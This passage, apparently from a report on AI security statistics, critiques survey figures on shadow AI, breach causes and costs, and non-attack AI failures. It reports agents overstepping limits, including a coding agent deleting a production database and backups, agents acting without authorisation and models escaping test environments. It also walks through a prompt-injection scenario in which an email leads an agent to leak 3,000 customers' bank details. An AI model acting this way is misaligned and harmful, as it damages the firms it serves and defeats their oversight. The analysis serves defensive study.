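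*Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) reports that only 49 per cent of incidents involving unapproved AI tools led to data loss or compromise. That is about 21 per cent of the breached organisations (0.43 × 0.49), up from about 9 per cent in 2025 (0.20 × 0.44).

The share of organisations reporting an incident rose from 20 to 43 per cent. Organisations that were unsure in 2025 cannot account for all of this rise, because the 2025 figure would have been only 31 per cent even if every one of them had had an incident. IBM recruits different organisations each year and does not select them at random, so some of the rise may reflect differences between the samples. Firms might also have found more incidents by looking harder, although the share reporting regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34 to 29 per cent.

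### What shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach involving shadow AI at $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million in 2025. The averages for all breaches were $4.99 million and $4.44 million. Since those averages include the shadow AI breaches, comparing against them understates the difference. If 43 per cent of the breaches in 2026 cost $5.39 million on average, the others cost

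(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57 = $4.69 million

The gap is then about $700,000, compared with about $240,000 in 2025 by the same calculation. This assumes that IBM put every organisation that answered yes into the shadow AI group.

The widely quoted figure of $670,000 in IBM's 2025 report is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million). Breaches in the first group did not necessarily involve shadow AI.

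Some of the extra cost may come from where firms kept their data. In 2025, the data in shadow AI breaches was more often in public clouds or spread across several environments, and breaches in those places cost more. Applying IBM's average cost for each location to the mix in shadow AI breaches gives $4.53 million, about $80,000 more than the same calculation for all breaches. Location could therefore account for about that much of the $190,000 gap between shadow AI breaches and the overall average that year. If employees' AI tools spread the data, however, part of that $80,000 is still a cost of shadow AI.

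Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports two explanations from IBM: slower detection and penalties for the kinds of data exposed. Shadow AI breaches took 247 days to identify and contain, only six more than the overall figure of 241. The evidence for penalties is also weak, since 32 per cent of all breaches led to fines in 2025, while only 21 per cent of shadow AI incidents did in 2026.

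### Accounts, alerts and opinions

Verizon found that 67 per cent of people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. This is an imperfect measure of unapproved use, since a small firm may allow staff to use their own accounts. Verizon also reported that 45 per cent of employees were regular users of AI, "authorized or not", in the report's wording as quoted by the National Law Review. This figure is easier to misread, because the summary at the top of Verizon's release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gives it as the share of employees using unapproved "shadow AI". Further down, the release describes it as frequent use of AI tools.

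Personal accounts became slightly less common among AI users. According to DomainTools, Verizon's previous edition found that 14 per cent of employees routinely used generative AI on company devices, and 72 per cent of those used a non-corporate email address. That was about 10 per cent of all employees. If the new figure of 67 per cent applies to the 45 per cent who are regular users, the share of all employees using personal accounts has risen to about 30 per cent, because many more people now use AI.

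Akamai's 47 per cent may be lower than Verizon's 67 per cent because it counts conversations instead of people. The most active 5 per cent of users at LayerX's customers had at least 144 conversations each, compared with an average of 36, so they produced at least a fifth of all conversations (0.05 × 144 ÷ 36). If heavy users tend to have business licences, most conversations can run through corporate accounts even when most users use personal ones.

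Verizon also examined records from data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing data and blocks or reports anything that breaks the firm's rules. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in those records, and its share was four times the previous year's. Kiteworks, a data security vendor, puts the number of events involving generative AI tools at 858,440, and source code was the data most often involved. Each event is an alert, and the software may have blocked some of the uploads, so the total is not a count of leaks.

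HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. It reports that 76 per cent of organisations consider shadow AI a definite or probable problem, up from 61 per cent a year earlier. These figures measure opinion, not how many organisations have had an incident.

| Source | Figure | Share of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexDiscovery, on IBM's study | 43% | Organisations that had had a data breach | A security incident involving shadow AI |
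| IT Brew, on Verizon's study | 67% | People using AI services on company devices | Use of a non-corporate account |
| Verizon | 45% | Employees | Frequent use of AI tools, approved or not |
| Akamai | 47% | AI conversations at LayerX's customers | Use of a personal identity |
| IT Brew, on Check Point's survey | 41% | All respondents or only those with a confirmed incident | Unauthorised use of AI |
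| IT Brew, on Check Point's survey | 32% | All respondents or only those with a confirmed incident | Sensitive data leaked to or through AI services |
| HiddenLayer | 76% | Organisations surveyed | An opinion that shadow AI is a definite or probable problem |

### Whether shadow AI is a vulnerability

When Dana pastes the price list, the model works as intended, and no software update would prevent the exposure. She could expose the same prices by uploading them to a free translation site, and few people would call that a vulnerability in the translation software. On this view, Dana broke a rule, and Marlow should respond with training and supervision.

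Akamai recounts press reports from early 2026 that a US official had put internal documents from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, into a public AI system. The documents were unclassified but not meant for such systems, and the leak involved no attack or technical compromise.

IBM takes the opposite view and describes shadow AI as an attack surface that is hard to police. Marlow cannot require a second login step for Dana's personal account, delete its history or check whether a stranger has read it. An attacker who steals her chatbot password can get the prices without accessing Marlow's network. Akamai adds that traditional data loss prevention software looks for known files and fixed patterns, while staff give chatbots fragments and copied text over many prompts. A firm that would catch a file sent by email may therefore miss the same content pasted into a chatbot.

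The disagreement is partly about what the term refers to. Dana breached policy by pasting, but the weakness an attacker could use is the account, which holds Kestrel's prices beyond Marlow's control until someone deletes the conversation. A harmless question to the same chatbot would not create such a weakness. Shadow AI can therefore create a vulnerability even if the model has no flaw, because the fault lies in who controls the account and the data.

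The choice has a large effect on incident totals. IBM counts attacks on organisations' AI models or applications separately from shadow AI, and puts them at 21 per cent of breached organisations in 2026. Since some organisations may have had both kinds of incident, adding shadow AI gives a range:

| What counts as an AI incident | Share of breached organisations |
|---|---|
| Attacks on AI models or applications | 21% |
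| Those attacks and shadow AI incidents with data loss or compromise | 21% to 42% |
| Those attacks and all shadow AI incidents | 43% to 64% |

Check Point's 54 per cent includes unauthorised use of AI. If its categories are shares of all respondents and cover every incident, the figure would be between 37 and 54 per cent without unauthorised use. The exact figure depends on how many respondents named more than one category.

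A count of security incidents should include staff use of unapproved AI tools only when data reached someone not entitled to it, and should list those cases separately from attacks. If every unapproved use counted, a firm with strict rules would report more incidents than a permissive one whose staff behaved the same way.

### Bans and approved alternatives

There is little evidence on whether bans reduce shadow AI. IBM found that the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45 to 38 per cent while shadow AI incidents doubled. Few-Wiegratz, writing for a vendor of governance software, says that these trends "move together", but two annual figures from different organisations cannot show that one trend caused the other. It would be useful to compare firms with and without approval processes in the same year.

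The effect of a ban is also hard to measure. If Marlow blocks chatbots on its network, its monitoring software will record less use, but Dana can photograph the price list and upload it from her phone.

Akamai's figures for individual products seem to support giving staff an approved tool, but they do not show whether people gave up their personal chatbots when their employers bought an alternative. Corporate accounts carried 98 per cent of conversations on Gemini Enterprise and 91 per cent on Microsoft 365 Copilot, while personal accounts carried more than 60 per cent on ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Firms buy the first two products for their staff, so most of the accounts on them should be corporate anyway. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* suggests that some employees might keep using personal chatbots because they find the approved tool slower or more restricted.

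The share of users on personal accounts in Verizon's data fell from 72 to 67 per cent, perhaps because approved tools drew some people away from those accounts. Alternatively, existing users may have kept their personal accounts while new users were more likely to start with a work account.

Marlow could test this itself by giving an approved chatbot to half of its departments, chosen at random, and comparing how much each half uses personal accounts before the change and three months after it. It would also need an anonymous survey about phone use, because its network records would not capture it.

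## Whether AI breaches begin in the model or around it

An attacker who wants data from Marlow's own assistant has to find a way in, which isn't necessary when Dana pastes a price list into her own chatbot. The attacker may get in through the model, the software and accounts around it, or both. IBM, Tenable and HiddenLayer have published survey figures on the causes of such breaches.

### The reported causes

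The two most common causes in IBM (2026) were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, at 27 per cent each. IBM describes both as weaknesses in surrounding systems. Joos writes that one of these was the entry point in about one in five affected companies, which cannot be right if either cause alone accounts for 27 per cent. He may have confused this figure with the share of all organisations in the study that reported a breach of their AI, which was also about one in five.

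The table compares these figures with those from IBM's 2025 edition, HiddenLayer, and Tenable's survey with the CSA (as reported by Security Boulevard). Model evasion, one of the 2025 categories, is when an attacker manipulates a model's input to make the model misbehave.

| Survey | Reported cause | Share | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins | 27% | Around the model, perhaps also in it |
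| IBM, 2026 | Cloud misconfiguration | 27% | Around the model |
| IBM, 2025 | Supply chain, including applications, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | Around the model, perhaps also in it |
| IBM, 2025 | Model inversion | 24% | In the model |
| IBM, 2025 | Model evasion | 21% | In the model |
| IBM, 2025 | Prompt injection | 17% | In the model, usually with too much access around it |
| IBM, 2025 | Data poisoning | 15% | In the model |
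| Tenable and CSA | Exploited software vulnerabilities | 21% | Around the model |
| Tenable and CSA | AI model flaws | 19% | In the model, if respondents used the term strictly |
| Tenable and CSA | Insider threats | 18% | Around the model |
| Tenable and CSA | Misconfigured cloud settings | 16% | Around the model |
| HiddenLayer | Malware in public model and code repositories | 35% | Mostly around the model |
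| HiddenLayer | Link to an AI agent | More than 1 in 8 | Either |

The reports' categories do not match. Suppose a Marlow programmer downloads a model whose file runs a command that steals cloud keys. HiddenLayer would count this as malware from a public repository, and IBM's 2025 edition would count it as a supply chain compromise. A respondent to Tenable's survey might well choose "AI model flaws" because the command arrived with a model, even though the model's behaviour had nothing to do with the theft. HiddenLayer's figure for agents does not identify a cause, because an intruder can reach an agent with either a stolen token or an injected email.

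The vendors' interests may also affect the rankings. Software vulnerabilities came first in the survey by Tenable, which sells tools for finding them. Malware in repositories came first in the survey by HiddenLayer, which sells checks on models and other AI files before firms use them. The answers may still be accurate, but whoever writes a questionnaire decides which causes respondents can choose from.

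Tenable's ranking is also uncertain because software vulnerabilities led model flaws by only two points. The 34 per cent who reported an AI-related breach amount to about 350 people if they are a share of the whole sample, or about 190 if they are a share of those already using AI. The margin of error on the gap would be roughly seven points in the larger group and nine in the smaller one, so model flaws could have been the most common cause.

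IBM's 2025 ranking depends on how finely it divided the causes. Supply chain compromise came first with 30 per cent, but IBM treated it as one broad category and split attacks on the model into four, which add up to 77 per cent. Organisations could give several answers, so between 24 and 77 per cent named at least one of the four. That share would be below 30 per cent only if those organisations named more than two and a half kinds of model attack each, on average. If IBM had combined the four, attacks on the model would therefore probably have come first.

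### IBM's argument that the model is not the problem

In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, IBM argues roughly as follows:

1. The most common causes of AI breaches are weaknesses in surrounding systems, such as APIs and cloud settings.
2. Firms that use open-source AI and firms that buy it from a vendor have similar rates of security incidents.
3. If flaws in models were the main problem, the causes would more often lie in the model, and the choice of model would affect the rate.
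4. The problem is therefore how firms secure AI, and not the model.

IBM itself states this conclusion more cautiously, attributing "many" AI breaches to weaknesses in a firm's environment "rather than flaws inherent to a specific model". Press accounts go further. Joos writes that the problem rarely starts with the model, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) contrasts mundane infrastructure gaps with "exotic model attacks".

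The first premise leaves many breaches unexplained. The two leading causes account for at most 54 per cent of the organisations with an AI breach, and fewer if some organisations named both, as IBM allowed in 2025. Baker Donelson reports that 21 per cent of the 602 organisations, or about 126, had an AI breach, so at least 58 had neither of the leading causes. Some of those may have lost a password or had a dishonest employee, which would also be weaknesses outside the model, but IBM's release does not give the other causes.

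The model may also have contributed to the 54 per cent. A "compromised plug-in" can be one with a bug, one with a stolen token, or one that an attacker tricked the model into using. In the GitHub demonstration, the connector had no bug and nobody stole its token, yet it copied private data into a public repository. A security manager who found that in the logs could reasonably report a compromised plug-in, a prompt injection or both.

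The second premise may rest on shares of incidents that IBM has called rates. In 2025, IBM reported that 29 per cent of AI security incidents involved AI that a vendor ran as an online service, 26 per cent involved open-source AI, 26 per cent involved in-house models, and 19 per cent involved vendors' products on the firm's own computers. Calculating a rate also requires the number of firms using each kind. Suppose 800 firms use a vendor's online service and have 29 incidents, while 200 use open-source AI and have 26. The shares are nearly equal, but the rates are 3.6 and 13 incidents per 100 firms. If IBM calculated the 2026 figures the same way, they do not show that the risks are similar.

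Even equal rates across IBM's groups would not rule out the model as a cause of breaches, because every current language model can mistake data for instructions, whether a firm downloads it or rents it. Models differ in how often injections succeed against them, but each of IBM's groups includes both strong and weak ones. In the Gray Swan contest limited to indirect attacks, the most and least resistant models both came from large vendors. A better comparison would test whether, among firms that give their assistants the same access, those with more resistant models had fewer breaches.

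IBM's report also contains a tension. In a passage that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, IBM's researchers call inversion and prompt injection "behavioral attacks" that undermine how models "reason and respond". IBM therefore considers the model part of the problem in at least those breaches.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that many AI breaches involve a weakness the firm's own staff could have fixed, whichever model it had chosen. This can be true even if the model was also at fault, because restricting a model's access limits what an attacker can do by manipulating it.

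### Model flaws that nobody recognises

Surveys may undercount model flaws because firms have trouble recognising them. An investigator can trace a leak from a misconfigured storage folder by checking the folder's settings. After a prompt injection, however, the log may show only that a connector fetched a file, so the firm may blame the connector rather than the model.

Few firms look for such flaws. In Tenable's survey, only 26 per cent ran security tests designed for AI. In IBM's 2025 study, 23 per cent tested their models with simulated attacks and 16 per cent used AI security tools. HiddenLayer found that 31 per cent of firms did not know whether they had had an AI security breach in the past 12 months. In IBM's 2025 study, 13 per cent of organisations reported a breach of their AI and another 8 per cent did not know whether they had had one. Together these make 21 per cent, the same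 as the share that reported a breach a year later, so better detection alone could explain the rise, although IBM studied different organisations in the two years.

HiddenLayer also reports that 53 per cent of respondents had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, though 85 per cent favoured mandatory disclosure. This underreporting distorts the breakdown by cause only if firms hide some kinds of breach more than others.

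A difference in recognition can have a large effect on that breakdown. If *m* is the true share of breaches caused by model flaws, *a* is the chance that a firm recognises and reports such a breach, and *b* is the same chance for other causes, then

reported share = *ma* ÷ (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

The four causes in Tenable's survey add up to 74 per cent, and model flaws account for 19 points of that, or about a quarter. If each respondent named one cause, and firms recognised model flaws a third as often as the other causes, the true share of model flaws would be (3 × 19) ÷ (3 × 19 + 55), or 51 per cent. The factor of three is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often firms recognise either kind of cause. Respondents can also make the opposite mistake, for example by reporting a malicious file as a model flaw.

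### Whether attackers prefer easier routes

Model flaws may also be rare in breach reports because attackers seldom need them. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes IBM's view that basic gaps in access control lead to incidents that "don't even require attacker sophistication". A thief with a valid token can export a customer database without deceiving a model, and can use the same method on other victims.

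Known cases fit this explanation. The Salesloft Drift thieves used stolen tokens, the LiteLLM attackers put malware in a package, and the Langflow flaw let a visitor run code without a prompt. EchoLeak and the GitHub attack did depend on deceiving a model, but they were demonstrations. These cases have the same bias as the surveys, however, since stolen tokens and malicious packages leave evidence that investigators know how to find. IBM's remark is also a judgement about weak controls. IBM did not measure how attackers choose between routes.

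The explanation is more convincing for some attacks than for others. Inversion and membership inference take many queries and some guesswork, and an attacker who wants customer records will usually find it easier to steal a password. Prompt injection can take as little as one email. If Marlow's assistant can read all its contracts and send mail to anyone, injection may be the easiest way in, even if most attempts fail.

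Attackers' preferences may also change as agents gain more access. Marta Janus, a researcher at HiddenLayer, argues that once agents can browse the web and run code, prompt injection is "no longer just a model flaw" but a direct way to compromise a system. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, but her point holds for the GitHub demonstration, where the model's mistake mattered only because a connector could act on it.

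The conventional route is probably the main reason for the lack of confirmed inversion and poisoning cases. For prompt injection, poor detection is a serious alternative explanation, and the surveys cannot separate the two explanations.

### The cost of inversion and prompt injection

IBM puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* links the cost of inversion to the growing difficulty of protecting training data.

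These averages come from small groups. In 2025, 13 per cent of 600 organisations, or about 78, had a breach of their AI. Of those, about 19 (24 per cent) reported inversion and about 13 (17 per cent) reported prompt injection. If the shares were the same in 2026, about 30 of the 126 organisations reported inversion and 21 reported prompt injection. If IBM put all the causes in one list, neither number can be much above 34, because the two most common causes were each reported by 27 per cent of the organisations. An organisation that reported both attacks would count in both averages, each time with the full cost of its breach.

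In groups this small, location alone could produce the whole difference. Baker Donelson gives the average cost of a US breach as $11.5 million. US organisations made up 11 per cent of IBM's 2025 sample, and if the share was the same in 2026, the average elsewhere was

(4.99 − 0.11 × 11.5) ÷ 0.89 = $4.19 million

A group in which 26 per cent of the organisations were American would then average $6.07 million per breach, even if inversion added nothing to the cost. In a group of 30, that is about eight US organisations instead of the expected three. Industry could have a similar effect, since breaches in financial services cost $6.29 million on average, more than the figure for inversion.

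IBM warned in its 2025 edition against applying margins of error to its data. It also extrapolated part of the costs, such as the value of lost customers. Choosing the most expensive type of attack for a headline is also a problem, because when several small groups have similar true costs, a few expensive cases often determine which group has the highest average.

In other IBM figures for 2025, breaches that targeted AI cost $4.46 million on average, only slightly more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches. Baker Donelson also lists cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads among the costliest incidents of 2026, so a high cost does not distinguish attacks on the model from weaknesses around it.

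Joos reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for those without. But these two averages produce the overall figure of $4.99 million only if about 46 per cent of breaches involved AI:

(4.99 − 4.70) ÷ (5.33 − 4.70) = 0.46

That is more than twice the share with an attack on an AI model or application. The group must include something else, probably shadow AI, so the $5.33 million is not the cost of an attack on a model. (Security Management's headline causes further confusion by giving $6 million, IBM's average for AI-enabled breaches, as the average for all breaches.)

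Respondents also probably could not tell inversion from other leaks, since confirming it means tracing the data to the model's training set. IBM's 2025 study is based on interviews with 3,470 people, including chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff, few of whom are likely to have traced data this way.

The size of the breaches adds to the doubt. According to Security Management, breaches in the 2026 study exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records. Reconstructing thousands of records from a model's answers would take a lot of work, while an assistant with too much access can retrieve them word for word from a database. More organisations also reported inversion than prompt injection in 2025, although injection is much easier to attempt. Some respondents probably used "inversion" for any leak of private data through a model's answers. If so, the $6.07 million figure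 partly reflects the cost of ordinary access failures.

### Testing for cause

A more useful way to assign causes is to ask, for each flaw, whether the incident would have happened with that flaw removed.

Suppose Marlow has an agent that answers emails about returned goods. The agent only needs to look up the customer who wrote, but its access token opens every customer's record, including bank details for refunds. A fraudster sends a return request with an extra paragraph telling the agent to attach the bank details of all customers in the region, supposedly for an audit. The agent does so, sending 3,000 customers' details outside the firm.

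| | Token opens every customer's record | Token opens only the sender's record |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys the paragraph | 3,000 customers' details leak | The fraudster receives only his own details |
| Model ignores the paragraph | No leak | No leak |

Removing either flaw would have prevented the breach, so both caused it. Marlow would have to choose one if a survey allowed only one answer. The manager who issued the token might blame the model, while the team that chose the model might blame the token. If the survey allows several answers, the breach counts in two categories, and the percentages can total more than 100.

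The two flaws contributed equally to the breach, but Marlow can reliably fix only one of them. It can replace the token with one that grants less access, and that limit would hold no matter how many emails the fraudster sent. It cannot buy a model that ignores every injected instruction, so a fraudster who kept trying might eventually succeed.

The test can mislead when an attacker has a second way in. If the fraudster had also found the agent's token in an old script and would have used it after the email failed, fixing the model would not have prevented the theft. The model's flaw would then fail the test, even though the fraudster used it to steal the data. An investigator therefore also has to record the route the attacker actually took.

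Surveys could apply the test by asking whether each breach would have happened with a model that ignored the attacker's text, and whether it would have happened with correct settings and narrower access. Suppose that of 100 breaches, 50 needed only a weakness around the model, 10 needed only a flaw in the model, and 40 needed both. Correct settings and narrower access would have prevented 90 of them, and a better model would have prevented 50. IBM and a critic could then both be right if IBM said that most AI breaches involve surrounding systems and the critic said that half involve the model.

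The theft of METR's key would be hard to classify in any of the published surveys, because it depended on both an app whose login had failed and an agent that gave the key to a stranger.

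## Security incidents compared with other AI failures in firms

Marlow can also lose money when nobody attacks its assistant. The assistant may misread a contract, or an agent may take an unwanted step. To decide how much to spend on security and how much on checking the model's work, Marlow needs to know how often each kind of failure happens and how much it costs.

### Kinds of AI failure

Apart from attacks and leaks, AI can fail a firm in several ways:

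| Failure | Example at Marlow | Whether it is also a security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The assistant tells Dana that Kestrel owes a 5 per cent penalty when the contract says 2 | No, unless someone altered the contract or the model |
| Unintended action by an agent | An agent cancels forty open orders while tidying a list | Only on a literal reading, because the orders are now wrong |
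| Breach of law or privacy | Marlow trains a model on customers' letters without the consent it needs | Not if only authorised people and programs read the letters |
| Bias | A hiring model marks down applicants from one group | No |
| Outage | The supplier's servers fail and the assistant stops for a day | Only on a literal reading, unless an attacker caused it |
| Project without value | Marlow abandons a forecasting tool that saves no money | No |

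An abandoned project is a failed investment rather than an incident, because the firm has lost only what it spent. Abandoned projects would outnumber the incidents in any count of failures that included both. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey of AI use (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, but not all of the other 63 per cent had an AI failure. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, a trade press article (Mills, 2026), cites RAND research that blamed 80.3 per cent of "AI project failures" on missing checks and audit trails. That figure is a share of failed projects, so it does not show how many projects failed or whether any of them did harm.

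Bias can be expensive even when the software is secure, because an AI tool can discriminate without anyone tampering with it. Mills recalls that Amazon gave up an AI hiring tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

Other cases are harder to classify. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic text and praised Hitler when users prompted it to. Stanford HAI notes that this began shortly after an update relaxed Grok's safety filters. Some of the prompts might count as jailbreaks, but xAI had loosened the filters itself, so this is mainly a case of harmful output.

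### Failures that firms report

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) allows the most direct comparison between security and other failures. It reports the 2025 edition of McKinsey's survey of AI use, which is separate from the survey McKinsey runs with Stanford HAI. Of the 1,993 people who answered online, 1,753 worked for organisations that regularly used AI, and 51 per cent of those reported at least one negative consequence in the past year. Nearly a third reported consequences from inaccuracy.

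IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade press account, gives the figures as 30 per cent for inaccuracy, 10 per cent for cybersecurity and 8 per cent for regulatory compliance. It wrongly calls these the three most common problems. Singla and colleagues found that the second most common was explainability, meaning that people could not tell how an AI system had reached its result. Their chart also contains values of 14 and 11 per cent, so cybersecurity was fourth at best.

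Inaccuracy was about three times as common as cybersecurity problems, a gap too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. But inaccuracy may be easier to notice. Anyone who uses an assistant will see some wrong answers, while only the security staff may know about a breach, and the survey covered employees at all levels. It is also unclear from the label "cybersecurity" whether someone attacked the firm's AI, used AI to attack the firm, or exploited insecure code that a model had written.

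The 51 per cent that reported a negative consequence is also far above the 8 per cent of organisations that reported an AI incident in McKinsey's survey with Stanford HAI. Most of those consequences, such as a wrong figure that a colleague corrected before the report went out, may have been too minor to meet the OECD's harm test.

Almost every firm that uses a language model often will receive some wrong output. On a leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, the 15 best models added false information to between 1.8 and 5.4 per cent of their summaries of news articles. If Marlow's staff requested 100 summaries a week and 2 per cent contained an error, they would receive about a hundred faulty summaries a year. Whether Marlow reported a negative consequence would depend on who noticed the errors and what had happened by then.

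Firms that use AI more have more chances to fail. Singla and colleagues found that the firms gaining most from AI had deployed twice as many uses of it as the others and were more likely to report negative consequences. If each use had a 7 per cent chance of causing trouble in a year, independently of the rest, a firm with ten uses would have a 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52 per cent chance of at least one problem, and a firm with twenty equally reliable uses would have a 77 per cent chance. A rise in the share of affected firms could therefore be due entirely to firms using more AI.

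BSI, the British standards body, published the study *The cost of AI failure* in October 2026. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats the study's main result, that 75 per cent of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. The Japanese site Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026) describes the survey, for which the research company FocalData questioned 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August. Failures included false or invented output, wrong information given to customers, inappropriate chatbot replies and agents that did not work as intended. Of the firms with a failure, 92 per cent had more than one.

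None of these types of failure is an attack. "Security breach" appears among the effects of failures instead, and affected firms could name several effects:

| Effect | Share of firms with a failure | Share of all firms (× 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted working time | 44% | 33% |
| Security breach | 30% | 23% |
| Regulatory or compliance problem | 29% | 22% |
| Effect on safety | 28% | 21% |
| Financial loss | 27% | 20% |
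| Damage to reputation | 21% | 16% |

If these answers are right, AI failures led to a security breach at 23 per cent of firms. An agent could cause such a breach without any attacker by sending a file to the wrong customer. But 23 per cent is nearly four times the rough estimate of 6 per cent for breaches of firms' own AI, and the respondents, who were managers and executives from many fields, may have used the word "breach" loosely. More of them reported a breach than a financial loss, which suggests that many of the breaches were small. BSI sells training and certification for managing AI, so it benefits if firms worry about AI failures of every kind.

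The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) reported an even higher figure. Of the UK organisations it surveyed, 98 per cent had suffered losses from "AI-related risks". The risks they named most often were non-compliance with regulations (57 per cent), inaccurate or poor-quality training data (53 per cent) and energy use that hurt their sustainability goals (52 per cent). Cybersecurity was not in the top three. A definition that includes high energy use will cover practically every firm, so the 98 per cent figure is a poor measure of failures.

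In all of these surveys, firms report other AI failures much more often than security problems. None of the surveys lists outages as a type of failure, even though a supplier's outage can stop work at thousands of firms at once.

### Risks that firms fear

Firms may fear a risk that has never harmed them. In their joint survey, Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked which AI risks respondents considered relevant and which ones their organisations were actively mitigating. These are some of the results for the latest round:

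| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |

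With about 500 organisations in the sample, the margin of error on the top two figures is about four points, so inaccuracy and cybersecurity are practically tied. A year earlier, cybersecurity had led by 66 to 60 per cent. Over the same period, the share of organisations acting on inaccuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, while the share acting on cybersecurity rose from 53 to 61 per cent.

Respondents thus considered the two risks about equally relevant, although inaccuracy had caused problems about three times as often in McKinsey's other survey. They may have expected a breach to do more damage than a wrong answer. The result could also reflect who was asked. Many respondents were responsible for AI governance, and Stanford HAI reports that the information security department was most often in charge of this, at 21 per cent of organisations. Ticking "relevant" also doesn't show how serious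 a respondent considers the risk.

The largest gap in the table concerns autonomous or unintended actions. Only 29 per cent of organisations were mitigating this risk, about two-thirds of the share that considered it relevant. Yet when asked what kept them from using agents at full scale, 62 per cent named "security and risk concerns", compared with 38 per cent who named technical limitations. It is unclear from that answer whether they were more afraid of attackers or of the agents' own mistakes, because it combines security with every other risk. McKinsey interprets the result as a lack of confidence in deploying autonomous systems safely.

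McKinsey's 2026 survey of AI use does not help with this comparison. Tinkoff and colleagues report which risks organisations were working to mitigate, whereas the 10 per cent figure from 2025 measures harm. Their two cybersecurity categories, "AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities" and "AI-driven social engineering", both describe attacks made with AI. Protecting a firm's own assistant against prompt injection fits neither category well, and the 2025 figure may cover a different kind of attack.

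Companies' annual reports are another source on the risks they fear. A listed US company must describe the risks that could seriously affect its business, so its filing may mention both hackers and false AI output even if neither has harmed it. Its lawyers have good reason to include any risk that shareholders might later accuse it of concealing, so a rise in such mentions could reflect legal caution as much as actual incidents.

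BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) examines how multinationals discuss AI in their annual reports and measures how strongly they associate various topics with it. BSI groups these topics under six headings, one of which, "risk and security", combines attacks with other dangers. BSI also polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries to see whether their views differed from what companies published. The comparison is useful because managers have less reason to seek legal advice before answering a poll than companies do before publishing an annual report.

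### Agents that do damage without an attacker

An agent's mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's because it can take effect without a person acting on it. If the assistant quotes the wrong penalty, Dana may notice before she writes to Kestrel, but she can't catch the error in time if an agent sends the letter itself.

According to Mills, the AI Incident Database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, and the largest category was agents acting on external systems without authorisation. At that rate the database would add about 716 incidents in a year, nearly twice the 362 it recorded for 2025. Some of the increase probably comes from press interest in AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models escaped from test environments in 2026. Those developers' tests are not typical of how ordinary firms use agents.

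The Zenity-sponsored survey covers behaviour closer to ordinary use. According to the title of its announcement, agents had exceeded their permitted scope at more than half of organisations. This need not cause harm. For example, an agent asked to check one invoice might also read the next.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a firm's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. Mills attributes the deletion to a credential error and an unchecked API token, and writes that there was no human approval step. The article is a weak source and contradicts itself. According to its summary, the deletion was one of 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute logged. According to its main text, the AI Incident Database logged the deletion, and the institute's 19 cases involved major AI developers. The second version is more plausible because the accident happened at a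 customer's company rather than at a major AI developer.

Several controls might have prevented or limited the loss:

| Control | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| A token that can change records but not delete a database | The system refuses the command |
| A person must approve every deletion | The agent waits, and the data survives if the person reads the request carefully |
| Backups under a separate account | The live data disappears, but the company can restore it |
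| An alert to staff and a way to stop the agent | The data is gone before anyone can react |

Many firms lack the last of these controls, but it would have helped little here. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI rewrites breach economics, hits BFSI and energy sectors hardest* that only 40 per cent of the 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders surveyed by Kiteworks could quickly terminate an agent that behaved unexpectedly. Even their firms would be unlikely to do so within nine seconds. Termination is more useful against slower failures. If an agent sends one wrong invoice a minute, stopping it after ten minutes prevents most of the damage.

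Only 37 per cent of those firms could enforce limits on what an agent used data for. Kumari also cites a March survey by EY in which 52 per cent of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. Quite possibly, nobody in such projects has compared the agent's permissions with what its task requires.

This deletion, like that of Marlow's delivery records, involved no attacker, so it counts as an AI failure and not a security incident. But the token was a vulnerability even under the narrow definition, because an attacker who stole it could presumably have deleted the same data.

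An agent accident should count as partly a security problem if narrower permissions would have prevented it while still allowing the agent to do its job. Without the second condition, almost every agent accident would count, because removing all of an agent's permissions would prevent the damage but also stop it from working. The coding agent presumably did not need the power to delete every backup, so its permissions were excessive.

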